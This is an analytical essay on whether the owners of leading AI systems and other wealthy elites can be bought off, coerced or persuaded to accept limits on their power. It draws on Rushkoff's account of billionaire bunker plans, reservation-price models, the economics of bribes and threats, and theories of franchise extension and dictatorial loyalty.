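# Can wealthy elites be bought off? Money, coercion, loyalty and persuasion, and the owners of AI

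## The question and its terms

Rulers and reformers have often paid powerful people to give up a privilege or stop opposing a change. Wealthy people have likewise paid soldiers, officials and voters to protect their own position. An old question in politics and economics is when such payments work and what a payer needs when they fail. That question now also applies to the small group of people who own the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

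In 2017 (the date given in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Douglas Rushkoff ’83 Explains the Post-Apocalyptic Plans of the Rich*, 2022), the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff travelled to a private resort to give a talk on the future of technology. Instead, according to his *Survival of the Richest*, five very rich men from the hedge-fund world questioned him for an hour. They began with investments and moved on to whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate change. Then the chief executive of a brokerage house, who had nearly finished building a bunker, asked how he could keep authority over his security force "after the event", the men's term for any disaster that would bring society down, from a nuclear explosion to a virus. They expected to need armed guards against angry crowds, but they did not know how they would pay the guards once money was worthless, or what would stop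 the guards from choosing their own leader.

This took up the rest of the hour. The men considered locking the food supply with combinations that only they knew, or making the guards wear disciplinary collars in return for their survival. They also wondered whether someone could build robots in time to do the guarding and the work. Rushkoff advised them to treat their guards like family now and to run their businesses in the same spirit, which would also make a disaster less likely. He writes that his optimism amused them but did not really convince them.

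This is one man's account of people he does not name, so nobody can check it against their memory of the meeting. Some details vary between tellings. Rushkoff (2022), in *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, a newspaper version, says that one of the men had a dozen Navy Seals (US naval special forces) ready to come to his compound on a signal, which the earlier essay does not mention. In the essay, the fee was about half Rushkoff's yearly salary as a professor. It was a third in WBUR's *In 'Survival of the Richest,' author Douglas Rushkoff examines the escape plans* (2022), a radio interview in which he also says that he wrote his book on the subject as a black comedy. These are reasons to be cautious about the details, but not to doubt that the meeting took place.

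The worry has some independent support. In *What separates the ultrarich from the just-plain-rich?* (Langfitt 2025), an interview for American public radio, the *New Yorker* writer Evan Osnos describes hearing of similar conversations among wealthy people after the financial crisis of 2008. They planned to escape on private planes, then began to wonder whether a pilot whose family they had left behind would fly them where they wanted to go or take the jet. Osnos's reporting makes it more likely that some rich people think about this, but it doesn't show how many.

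### Two questions about money and the wealthy

In Rushkoff's story, rich men pay their guards and ask what will secure the guards' cooperation when money no longer does. A government could also try paying the same men to accept limits on what they own or do. Evidence about whether the rich can buy cooperation does not settle whether they can be bought themselves.

The first question is whether a state or a public can pay the wealthy to accept limits on their power. One obvious difficulty is that they already have so much. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares today's fortunes with that of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, which came to about 2% of the yearly output of the United States. Amodei calculates that a similar share today would be about $600 billion, and he puts Elon Musk's wealth at roughly $700 billion.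 But the price depends on how much an owner values the particular power he is asked to give up. He may value it at far less than his whole fortune, or refuse to sell it at all.

The other question is whether the wealthy, as payers, can secure guards, staff, officials and voters with money, and whether they undervalue loyalty and persuasion. They undervalue these if they spend less on either than their own interests would justify. A tycoon who is cold to his guards and never faces a mutiny may have judged his position correctly.

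By that standard Rushkoff's account is weak evidence of undervaluing. The men had noticed that hired guards might turn on them, which people with a simple faith in money would not expect, but they then looked mostly for ways to do without the guards' goodwill. Rushkoff also gives some evidence about spending. JC Cole, a former president of the American chamber of commerce in Latvia, was offering investors a place in a guarded farm shelter for $3 million, along with a stake in a network of local farms meant to give the neighbours secure food before any crisis. When Rushkoff wrote in 2022, Cole had found no investors, while companies that sold private bunkers had customers. Perhaps rich people prefer bunkers to friendly neighbours, but they may also have thought the farms a poor investment.

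One person can have both roles. An owner who accepts compensation for a limit on his power can use the money to hire lobbyists against it.

### The vocabulary

Both questions need a small set of terms, some from economics and some from political science. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Buying off | Giving someone money or assets so that they give up a power or stop resisting | A government pays landowners to drop their opposition to a land reform |
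| Co-optation | Binding a possible opponent by giving them a stake, such as money, office or a share in decisions; buying off is its monetary form | A president gives a rebel leader a seat in the cabinet |
| Coercion | Changing what someone does by inflicting or threatening loss, prison or violence | A judge gets company records from a director by threatening him with prison |
| Loyalty | Willingness to go on supporting someone when a rival offers more or when support has become costly | A guard turns down double pay from his employer's enemy |
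| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or want without paying or threatening them | A campaigner convinces a banker that a new tax is fair |
| Payer and payee | The party that offers money for compliance, and the party whose compliance it seeks | A mine owner (payer) bribes a safety inspector (payee) |
| Reservation price | The smallest payment a payee would accept for complying | An heir would give up a title for $5 million and not for a dollar less |
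| Commitment problem | A deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep its promise later | A dictator refuses a pension for stepping down, because the next government could cancel it |
| Non-market pressure | Pressure that does not work through buying, selling, hiring or investing: law, taxation, votes, protest, disobedience, social norms and force | Voters elect a government that breaks up a monopoly |
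| AI owners | The people who own or effectively control the leading AI systems and the computing facilities that run them | A founder holds enough voting shares to decide what his AI company does |

Loyalty is easy to confuse with co-optation, as the example of Osnos's pilot shows. If the owner takes the pilot's family on board, he co-opts the pilot by giving him his own reason to fly the plane to safety. A loyal pilot would fly the owner out even when he could do better for himself by taking the jet. The two pilots would behave differently only if someone made them a better offer or flying became dangerous, so a long record of faithful service in quiet times is poor evidence of loyalty.

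Persuasion often costs money too. A candidate who buys television advertising pays the station, and the viewers who change their minds get nothing. If he hands out cash for votes, he is buying voters off, since each gives up the free use of a power, the vote. Total campaign spending is therefore weak evidence of whether a candidate relies on payment or on persuasion. One has to know who received the money and for what.

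The word "effectively" matters for AI owners because a chief executive with few shares may decide more than an investor with many. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei on the "certain randomness" by which a few people come to lead these companies. He said he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power was concentrating there, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

### Taxes, wages and appointments

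Three ordinary ways of moving money or influence resemble buying off. The first is taxation. A state can take money from the rich without their agreement because it can fine or imprison people who refuse to pay, so a tax is a form of coercion. But a minister who grants an industry a tax exemption so that its owners will stop fighting a new law is buying them off.

An ordinary wage pays for work, such as the hours a guard spends patrolling a fence. If the owner pays the guard extra so that he will not turn his gun on the house, the extra is buying off. One pay packet can contain both, and the payslip won't show how much is for each. As a rough test, the wage is what the owner would still pay if the guard had no means of harming him.

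Appointing someone to office is co-optation but not buying off, because the new minister receives a share in decisions. The difference matters in practice because a rebel who joins the cabinet gains a new position from which to resist, while a landowner who takes money and gives up his private militia is weaker than before. A post with a large salary and no duties, however, is buying off, because it gives the holder money but no share in decisions.

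### Threats and offers

Coercion needs a fuller definition than the table gives, since many proposals to the wealthy combine money with threats. Philosophers usually distinguish threats from offers. Kiener's *Coercion* describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. The philosopher Robert Nozick called the point of comparison for "worse" and "better" the baseline. He distinguished the statistical baseline, which is what would normally happen, from the moral baseline, which is what morally ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next day's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer relative to the statistical baseline but a threat relative to the moral one, because nobody should beat or own the man at all.

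Suppose a government tells an AI owner that it will leave his shares alone if he accepts public inspectors. This is a threat if the shares were otherwise safe, but a generous offer if parliament was already about to nationalise the company. Judging it against a moral baseline would mean arguing over whether he deserves his shares. The statistical baseline, which is what would normally have happened otherwise, is more useful for judging what works, because people who disagree about what the rich deserve can still agree on it. But it is harder to apply when a government is rewriting the rules, because that also changes what counts as normal.

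Some offers may also be coercive. Kiener cites the philosopher Zimmerman's argument that an offer can be coercive if the person making it actively keeps the other from a better situation. The locked food store in Rushkoff's story fits this closely, because the owner would offer the guards food in exchange for service while keeping them from food they could otherwise take. The food looks like a wage in kind, but the exchange depends on the store staying locked. The arrangement is also fragile, because armed guards could force the combination out of him.

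A warning differs from a threat. On Nozick's analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, one person coerces another only if he claims that he will bring about an unwelcome consequence himself, and the other finds the claim credible and gives way partly because of it. Amodei tells billionaires that if they do not support a good version of progressive taxation, they will get a bad version "designed by a mob". He does not say he would bring this about himself, so his argument is persuasion, although its force depends on what other people might do. The same sentence from a politician leading the mob would be a threat, and if the billionaires ignored it, it would be a failed attempt at coercion.

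### The strike and the vote

Strikes are a form of market leverage and votes are non-market pressure, though people often list them together as ways for ordinary citizens to restrain the powerful. Strikers withhold their labour, which the employer buys, and they hurt him because he cannot easily buy it elsewhere. This is market leverage even if the strikers' speeches are political. Consumers who boycott a company use market leverage too, by withholding purchases. A voter, by contrast, sells nothing to the person he votes against. An unemployed man's ballot counts for as much as an engineer's, and a law that follows from the election binds a company owner whether or not he has ever employed either of them.

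A soldier's refusal to fire on a crowd is harder to classify. It belongs with disobedience on the non-market side, because he is rejecting an order and a higher wage would not necessarily change his mind. But it resembles a strike in that the state pays him, and a ruler who needed no soldiers could ignore his refusal, just as an employer who needed no workers could ignore a strike.

AI raises the question because its owners may come to need fewer workers, guards or customers than earlier wealthy elites did. People would then have less to withhold from the owners, who would have less reason to bargain with them.

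People disagree about whether votes would keep their force in that situation. The forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* argues that strikes, boycotts and votes all depend on human labour being scarce enough to matter economically. Amodei holds a similar view, that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that without that need its implicit social contract may stop working. On this view, governments respect elections partly because they and their backers need the voters for other things. If that is right, the loss of market leverage would in time weaken the vote as well. But if governments respect elections mainly out of habit, law or fear of revolt, votes could keep their force even after strikes had lost theirs.

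## Models of what a wealthy person's compliance costs

A government that can still fine, tax or imprison a company's owner is in a different bargaining position from one that can only offer him money. Economists work out how much difference this makes by writing down a formula for what the owner wants and deriving from it his reservation price, the lowest payment he would accept to comply.

### The price of giving up control

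Take an owner with wealth W. Suppose that his welfare is ln(W), the natural logarithm of his wealth, plus an amount θ (the Greek letter theta) for as long as he controls his company. A government offers him a payment P to hand control over. He accepts if

ln(W + P) ≥ ln(W) + θ,

which means that the payment must be at least

P = W × (e^θ − 1).

The logarithm represents diminishing returns. Each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to welfare, about 0.69, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion adds as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. If θ is 0.5, control matters to the owner somewhat less than doubling his wealth would, and his price is about 65% of his wealth. That is $65 million for someone with $100 million and $6.5 billion for someone with $10 billion.

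These figures are only an illustration. The formula assumes that control is worth the same to an owner however rich he is, that he is certain to receive and keep the money, and that nothing changes if he refuses. It also leaves out any income he earns only because he is in charge, which he would want replaced too. The price depends heavily on θ, rising from 172% of his wealth at θ = 1 to more than six times his wealth at θ = 2.

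Share sales give a rough idea of θ. Buyers often pay more than the market price per share for a block that brings control of a company. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* explains that this premium reflects benefits only the controlling shareholder enjoys. *Private benefits of control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2004) estimated the premium from 393 sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries. On average, control was worth 14% of the company's equity, and country figures ranged from −4% to 65%. Suppose an owner's whole fortune is a 30% block in a company worth $1 billion. A premium of 14% of the company is $140 million, or 47% of his $300 million. If he sells at that price, his θ is at most about 0.38.

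So 0.5 is not absurd, but the sales are a poor guide to the owners who matter most here. Part of the premium pays for money that a controlling shareholder can direct to himself, which isn't attachment to control. More seriously, the data cover only owners who sold, so they exclude anyone who would turn down every offer.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), a set of experiments in France and Japan, gives some reason to doubt that θ reflects love of power. Participants valued control for its own sake, but of three possible motives (power, independence from others and self-reliance), only self-reliance had a significant effect. If company owners are similar, a rule that lets them keep running their own business but limits what it can do to other people might cost much less than buying them out. They may not be similar, since control of a large company brings power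 over thousands of people.

### What a threat does to the price

Now suppose that if the owner refuses, the government takes half of his wealth with probability q, although he keeps control either way. Refusing is then worth ln(W) + θ + q × ln(½) to him. Because ln(½) is about −0.69, the risk lowers this value by about 0.69q. With θ at 0.5, the prices are as follows.

| Chance of losing half his wealth if he refuses | Price as a share of wealth | Owner with $100 million | Owner with $10 billion |
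|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | $65 million | $6.5 billion |
| 20% | 44% | $44 million | $4.4 billion |
| 40% | 25% | $25 million | $2.5 billion |
| 60% | 9% | $9 million | $0.9 billion |
| 80% | Zero | Nothing | Nothing |

The owner's price falls to zero at a risk of about 72%. At 80%, he would pay about 5% of his wealth to hand over control and be out of danger.

The threat saves the payer more than the owner's expected loss. A 40% chance of losing half his wealth is an expected loss of 20%, but it lowers the price by 40 percentage points. This is partly because the owner dislikes risk and would give up 24% of his wealth to avoid this one. The rest comes from diminishing returns. The last dollars of a very large payment are worth little to the owner, so replacing some of that payment with a threat saves the payer a lot of money.

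The price also depends on what the government threatens to take. If the penalty removed his control along with half his wealth, the same 40% risk would lower the price to about 2%, because he gives up less by complying when he may well lose his company even if he refuses.

The law's starting point has a similar effect. The owner who demands 65% of his wealth to give up control would pay at most 39% of it to get control back if the law had already given it to someone else. The figures differ because a payment to him has no upper limit, while anything he pays must come out of what he has. He would also spend up to 39% on lawyers and lobbyists if they could guarantee him victory over a transfer without compensation. For the owner with $10 billion, that is $3.9 billion, so a change in the law should not be treated as a free alternative to buying him off.

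### Growth and generosity

If an economic boom doubles everyone's wealth, the owner's price stays at 65% of his wealth, so it doubles in dollars. A government whose revenue has also doubled finds him as hard to afford as before. Growth makes him easier to buy off only if the payer's means grow faster than his wealth, and harder if they grow more slowly.

Diminishing returns also explain how rich people can be both generous and hard to buy. The owner with $10 billion who gives $100 million to a hospital loses about 0.01 of welfare, as much as an owner with $100 million loses by giving $1 million. Each extra dollar matters little to him, so he gives money away easily, but it also takes $6.5 billion to make up for a welfare loss of 0.5. A record of large donations is therefore poor evidence that money would move a donor to give up control. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since a person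 who gives money away freely probably doesn't badly want more.

In the models so far, every owner has had a price, however high, because logarithmic welfare rises ever more slowly with wealth but never stops rising. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, calls the logarithm a common representation of consumer preferences. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Jones, models how much risk of human extinction people would accept in return for faster growth from AI. With logarithmic welfare, according to SIEPR, they would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for a fifty-fold rise in consumption. They became far more cautious when Jones used formulas in which the value of extra money falls faster and welfare has a ceiling.

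A ceiling on welfare from money changes the price of control just as sharply. Suppose that welfare is −100/W, with W in millions of dollars, so that it rises towards zero but never reaches it. An owner with $100 million and a θ of 0.5 would sell control for another $100 million. If his wealth doubles before anyone makes him an offer, his money gives him −0.5 and control adds 0.5, for a total of zero. Growth does matter for this owner, because no sum of money could now make up for losing control.

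Surveys of happiness suggest, as far as they go, that people do not behave as if the value of money had a ceiling. Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) used about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans and found that well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with no plateau above $75,000 a year. His follow-up, *Money and Happiness* (2024), compared a similar large sample with two groups of wealthy people, of 49 and 2,129, and found that a sizable upward trend continued among them. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*, he says that if money stops making a difference at some point, that point is probably much higher than people used to think. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, who studied millionaires, describe a large body of survey research in which life satisfaction keeps rising with income, but typically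 by smaller and smaller amounts.

This counts against a low ceiling. But comparing richer people with poorer ones doesn't show that money made the richer ones happier, since cheerful people may also earn more. A man can also be happier with $2 billion than with $1 billion and still refuse every offer for his company. The surveys provide evidence about the ln(W) term in the formula but don't measure θ.

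### Rank and power

People cannot all rise in rank at once, even if they all get richer. If the ten richest people in a country all double their fortunes, the fourth richest is still fourth. Power over a company is similar, because only one person can have the right to make the final decision. A government that takes this power from an owner can raise money to compensate him, but it can give him comparable power only by taking it from someone else, who will also want compensation. The government can then offer him only money, which may be a poor substitute for power if he can already buy whatever is for sale.

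Rank also affects the cost of buying several owners' compliance. Suppose each owner cares as much about his wealth relative to his peers' as about the wealth itself, so that his welfare also includes the logarithm of that ratio. If only one owner receives an offer, he would accept a payment of 28% of his wealth instead of 65%, because the payment also makes him richer relative to his peers. If all the owners bargain as a bloc, they will hold out for 65% each, since equal payments leave their relative wealth unchanged. A government would do better to approach them one at a time. Each would then accept 28% if he expected the others to accept, because refusing would leave him poorer relative to them.

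An owner may value control partly because it keeps his rivals from having more of it than he does. A limit that binds all of them equally weakens his position against them less than a limit on him alone, so he might accept it for a smaller payment, or for none. The exception is an owner who is in the lead and expected to stay there.

### Silver or lead

Threats and payments also work together when a private group does the paying. Colombian drug cartels used to send judges and other officials the question "Plata o plomo?" (silver or lead) in their first week in office, meaning they could take the bribe or be shot. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models this combination of bribes and threats. The threats in the model include smear campaigns and malicious lawsuits, so it also covers rich interest groups that would never use violence.

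The model begins before anyone offers a bribe. Citizens differ in ability, and each can earn a private salary equal to his ability. Public office pays a fixed wage. People apply if they expect to do at least as well in office as in private work, and the state appoints the most able applicant. The official's ability therefore equals what people expect the job to be worth.

The official controls some resources that a pressure group wants. The group makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, consisting of a bribe b if he gives way and a punishment p if he refuses. Giving way costs him c, which may be a bad conscience, the effort of keeping the secret or the risk of getting caught. Some officials cannot accept at all, because they are incorruptible or because someone is watching them, and the group punishes them for refusing. The others compare the wage plus b minus c with the wage minus p. They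 accept if

b ≥ c − p,

so the group pays exactly c − p. Every dollar's worth of threatened harm takes a dollar off the bribe.

An invented example shows how threats can make bribes smaller but more common. The wage is $150,000, c is $100,000, and half of all officials are unable to accept a bribe. The cost of punishing an official rises faster than the harm done. Doing $50,000 of harm costs the group $25,000, and doing $100,000 of harm costs it $100,000. Without threats, the group must pay a bribe of $100,000, so it seeks only favours worth at least that much. With threats, its cheapest combination is a $50,000 bribe and a threat of $50,000 in harm, and favours worth $75,000 are enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

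The official is worse off whether he accepts the bribe or refuses it. Accepting adds $50,000 to his $150,000 but costs him $100,000, while refusing costs him $50,000. Either way he ends up with $100,000, so nobody who could earn more than that elsewhere will apply for the job. If only bribes were possible, he would keep the full $150,000, because the bribe would exactly cover the cost of taking it. If thugs or hostile journalists become a quarter cheaper, the bribe falls to about $33,000, the smallest worthwhile favour to about $67,000, and the ability of officials, measured by what they could earn elsewhere, to $83,000.

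Dal Bó and colleagues therefore predict more corruption and less able officials in countries where groups can easily threaten officials. Cheaper bribes also spread corruption, but their effect on officials' ability is uncertain. Groups that were already active switch from threats to money, which officials prefer, but groups that previously could not afford to interfere start doing so, and they use threats too. Giving officials less money to hand out should lead to more able officials, because groups have less to gain from influencing them.

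Legal immunity for officials can reduce corruption where courts are weak, because it protects honest officials from false charges, but where courts work well it mainly protects guilty ones. In Argentina in 2002, the central bank's new president, Mario Blejer, asked for immunity partly because he was having trouble attracting distinguished people to its board, and he resigned when Congress refused.

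The damage can also reinforce itself. Less able officials enforce the law badly, which makes threats easier to use and drives away the next generation of able candidates. A temporary crackdown might therefore do lasting good if it were strong enough to break the cycle.

The model also offers an answer to the economist Gordon Tullock's puzzle of why interest groups in the United States spend so little on politics compared with what they stand to gain. A group need not pay a politician much if he fears making it an enemy. But the paper illustrates its predictions with cases and does not test them against data. Small payments also have other possible explanations, so a small bribe is at most a reason to look for a threat behind it.

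Most of the model's logic still applies when a government takes the group's place and threatens an owner. This includes the unwelcome result that if owners expect threats, some able people will choose not to build companies within that government's reach. The main difference is that a rich owner can fight back, while the official in the model can only accept or refuse. Suppose an owner faces the 40% risk of losing half his wealth and intends to refuse. He would spend up to 13% of his wealth to halve that risk, or $1.3 billion if he has $10 billion. That could pay for many lawyers and a campaign against the government.

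### Whether the threat is real

In the 2006 paper, officials believe that the group will punish refusal, and it does. This is a strong assumption, because punishing an official who has already refused costs money and doesn't get the group the favour. A group that dealt with only one official would therefore have no reason to carry out the punishment.

Reputation is the usual way to make a costly threat believable. In an appendix to the working paper of the same name (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2002), the group faces a new official in every period, forever. If it ever fails to punish a refusal, no later official believes its threats, and it must go back to paying full bribes or give up. It therefore compares the cost of one punishment with what its reputation will save it in future. In the invented example, a punishment costs $25,000 and the reputation saves an average of $12,500 per official,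 for favours worth at least $100,000. The group will punish if it values a dollar next period at two-thirds of a dollar today or more. A patient cartel would easily meet this condition, but a government that expects to lose office next year might not.

Few threateners can count on an endless supply of targets. A follow-up, *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (2005), published in a journal as Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2007), replaces that assumption with a limited number of officials who suspect that the group might be the kind that always punishes. A group that isn't that kind still has reason to act as if it were while there are officials left to impress. By the formula in the paper's numerical example, when five officials remain, a suspicion of just over 6% is enough to make such a group punish every refusal. When two remain it takes 77%, and with the last official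 the group doesn't punish at all. Even with only two officials, though, a small suspicion lets the group pay somewhat less. If the threatened harm is greater than what compliance costs the target, the payment turns negative and the target pays the group, just as the owner facing an 80% risk would pay to be left alone. On this account, lobbying and extortion differ mainly in how much harm the group can do.

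Dal Bó and colleagues apply this to Thomas Maloney, a judge in Chicago who took bribes from defendants. Richard Posner, a federal judge who dealt with an appeal by two men convicted in Maloney's court, wrote in 1996 that having an incentive to favour the prosecution when nobody had bribed him did not mean that Maloney had done so. The legal scholar Ian Ayres criticised this reasoning a year later, arguing that Maloney had a reason to be harsher on defendants who did not pay, so that later ones would fear him. Dal Bó and colleagues claim to settle the matter in Ayres's favour. They do show that the incentive would affect a calculating judge with even a short career ahead of him, but only the sentences Maloney gave could show whether it affected him.

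Reputations also attract another kind of imitator. *Payment, Protection and Punishment* (Smith and Varese, 2001) models shopkeepers who pay the Mafia out of fear, which encourages ordinary criminals to pose as mafiosi and demand money too. A shopkeeper who cannot tell them apart has some reason to test the demand by refusing, and if the man is a real mafioso, violence follows. In the simple model, only people who cannot accept the deal suffer violence. Here, so do some who would have paid had they been sure the demand came from the Mafia.

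An example in the 2006 paper suggests that threats can work without regular punishment. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, demanded the resignation of 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors under threat of kidnapping and murder. Two months later 222 of them, nearly half, had resigned, and two mayors had been killed. These figures cover only a short period and leave out kidnappings and attacks on other officials. Still, the mayors who resigned must have acted on their own estimate of the danger, which was high because of the FARC's earlier record. A former guerrilla, León Valencia, called it a "tremendously cheap and efficient tactic".

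The same point works against a government dealing with a rich owner. The 40% in the table is the owner's estimate of the risk, whatever the law provides. If no one like him has ever lost half his fortune for defying the state, he may put the risk near zero, and his price goes back to 65%. To change his mind, the government may have to penalize someone else first, at its own expense.

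## Models of broken promises, loyalty and persuasion

The owner in these formulas assumed that the government would pay him and that he would keep the money. But a promise of money can be as hard to believe as a threat, and this commitment problem can prevent a deal that both sides want.

### The ruler and the landowners

Suppose a ruler wants a group of landowners to disband their private army. The army is worth 60 (in millions) to them because of the tolls it collects, so 60 is their reservation price. Disbanding it is worth 150 to the ruler. He promises them 10 a year forever, starting now. At a discount factor of 0.9, money due next year is worth nine-tenths as much as money today, so the payments are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If he keeps his promise, the landowners gain 40 and the ruler gains 50.

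While the landowners have their army, they can inflict a loss of 120 on the ruler. Keeping his promise costs him 100, so he pays. Once they have disbanded it, they can inflict a loss of only 20, perhaps by hiding their harvests from his tax collectors. Stopping the payments would then save him 100 and cost him 20, so he would stop. The landowners can work this out in advance, so they refuse the offer. The ruler may be sincere when he makes it, but he would still gain by breaking his promise once the army is gone.

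A bigger promise makes things worse, because the ruler saves more by breaking it. Once disarmed, the landowners could force him to keep paying at most 2 a year, which is worth 20. Paying the whole 100 in advance doesn't help much either. The landowners might take the money and keep the army, and if they did disband it, the ruler could seize the money back at a cost of 20. They would need to hold the money somewhere he could not reach. Otherwise, something else would have to add at least 80 to the cost of breaking his word, such as a court he cannot overrule or other elites who would stop dealing with him. The landowners could also keep enough of their army to inflict a loss of 70, which would secure them 7 a year, but the ruler would then still face the armed elite he had paid to get rid of.

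An AI owner who sold control of his company to a government would be in much the same position. A later parliament could tax the payment away, and he would no longer have the company to bargain with.

In its background paper for the 2024 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) uses the commitment problem to explain why harmful institutions last. Rulers sometimes choose institutions that let them extract resources from the population at a cost to society as a whole. Replacing these institutions could in principle make everyone better off, including the rulers, if each side could rely on the other's promises.

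### The vote as a lasting promise

Two of the prizewinners, Acemoglu and Robinson, had applied the idea to an elite that needed to make a promise of its own. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they try to explain why the rich men who ran nineteenth-century European states gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. They argue that the elite feared revolution and could not credibly promise to keep sharing its wealth once the danger had passed.

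In this model, a rich minority holds power over a poor majority. Each year, the poor are able to revolt with probability q. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's capital. When the poor are able to revolt, the elite can tax itself and hand out the money while keeping power, or it can extend the vote, which lets the poor majority set taxes from then on. Taxation is limited because above a certain rate people move their capital into household production, which the state cannot tax.

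In an invented country, 80 poor people earn 10 a year each and 20 rich people earn 60 each. The highest workable tax is 30%, and sharing the revenue equally raises a poor person's income to 13. A revolution would destroy 52% of the capital and leave each poor person with 12 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, revolution is therefore worth 120 to a poor person, democracy is worth 130, and the old regime without transfers is worth 100. A single year of transfers raises the value of the old regime only to 103. If the elite makes transfers in every year when revolution threatens and in no other, the old regime is worth 103 + 27q, where q is the chance of such a threat in any future year. This exceeds 120 only if q is above about 63%.

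Temporary payments are enough when the threat comes often, because the poor can then expect to be paid often. When it comes rarely, the poor know that the money will soon stop, and only the vote will satisfy them. This is surprising, since one might expect a well-organised working class to win the vote sooner. Acemoglu and Robinson use it to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state under Bismarck without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. Greater inequality makes temporary payments less likely to be enough. If the rich in the example earned 65 instead of 60, the threat would have to arise in 76% of years before payments alone were enough.

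The dividing line is less clean than this suggests. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) amends the proposition that contains the result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that amendment. The example shows one difficulty. Suppose the threat arises in 30% of years and the poor expect to get the vote the next time it does. They would then accept a single year's transfer now, because waiting is worth about 125 to them and revolution only 120. The elite would rather pay once than give up power, so it would put off the reform. But if it did so every time, the old regime would be worth only 111 to the poor, and they would revolt. So the elite cannot be certain to reform at once, but it cannot delay forever either. The basic argument still holds, because payments that end when the danger does are not enough by themselves.

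Acemoglu and Robinson also consider what happens if people take into account how the elite behaved in the past. Temporary payments then prevent revolution in more cases, though not in all. A record of keeping promises can let the elite hand over less power.

The historical evidence for fear of revolution as a motive for reform is fairly good. Introducing the British reform bill in 1831, the prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." He was addressing men of property, so he had good reason to present the bill as a way to protect them. In the 1850s, when there was less unrest, the House of Commons showed little interest in further reform. It passed a second act in 1867, after an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park.

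Some of the same history fits the model badly. The 1832 act raised the electorate to 813,000 but left about 23 million people without a vote. In the model, a partial reform that leaves the poor in a minority does not work as a promise, because it does not change who sets taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can take the vote away again. A vote is harder to cancel than a payment, but someone still has to enforce it. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849 and removed 2.8 million men from the rolls the following year.

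The model leaves out persuasion, the possibility that members of the elite came to believe that excluding most people from politics was unjust. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changed values largely explain why British women got the vote, a reform that did not threaten the rich with higher taxes. They reject this explanation for poor men, mainly because of timing. Rousseau and Paine had readers all over Europe by the early nineteenth century, but Germany and Sweden democratised generations later. This is a reasonable objection to the view that ideas alone brought democracy. It is a weaker objection to the possibility that ideas spread slowly among the powerful and made some of them less willing to shoot at protesting crowds.

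### Buying loyalty without being able to see it

A ruler who cannot be held to his promises still needs people to guard him. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe models a dictator as producing power from repression and loyalty. The dictator buys loyalty by paying supporters more than they could earn elsewhere. They support him now because they expect rewards later, so their loyalty builds up like an investment, which they lose if he falls or dismisses them.

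Suppose a general earns 10 a year more than he would in any other job. That extra pay is worth 100 to him at a discount factor of 0.9. If he has a 50% chance of being caught and dismissed for plotting, plotting costs him 50 on average, so he will turn down any smaller bribe. A dictator with better spies could pay him less and still have him refuse the same bribes.

A dictator could also save money if he knew which generals would stand by him without the extra pay, but their fear of him keeps him from finding out. A general who might be shot for grumbling will praise the dictator whatever he thinks, so the dictator learns nothing from the praise. Wintrobe calls this the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a dictator, the less he knows about how much support he has. His obvious response is to overpay everyone who could harm him, including those who would have been loyal anyway. A rich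 employer whose staff fear losing their jobs has a milder form of the same problem.

Wintrobe's main result is that when loyalty becomes easier to get, for instance because the economy is doing well, a dictator's response depends on what he wants power for. A "tinpot" dictator wants only to stay in office and enjoy the proceeds, so he cuts back on repression. A "totalitarian" one wants as much power as he can get, so he uses the opportunity to repress people more.

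### Loyalty from people who are easy to replace

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues explain in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) why some leaders can buy loyalty very cheaply. Their selectorate theory starts from two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and could become one of his supporters. The winning coalition, W, is as many supporters as he needs to stay in power. A challenger tries to tempt coalition members away.

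In a simplified version, the challenger offers to share all the state's revenue, R, among his coalition, which comes to R/W each. But once in power he can choose anyone from the selectorate, so a supporter who defects to him has only a W/S chance of a place in the coalition. On average, defecting is worth R/W × W/S, or R/S. The leader only has to match this for each supporter, and he can keep the rest.

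The table assumes yearly revenue of $100 million.

| Supporters needed | People to choose from | Pay per supporter | Total cost | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | $99 million |
| 10 | 20 | $5 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 500 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $50 million | $50 million |
| 12 | 12 | $8.3 million | $100 million | Nothing |

With ten supporters and a thousand possible replacements, loyalty costs the leader 1% of revenue, because a challenger cannot credibly promise defectors a permanent place, though he would like to. With 500 supporters, the leader has to spend half the revenue on fairly small individual payments. He may do better to spend the money on roads or courts, which benefit all his supporters and everyone else as well. This leads to the theory's best-known prediction, that leaders pay their supporters privately when they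 depend on a few people and provide public goods when they depend on many.

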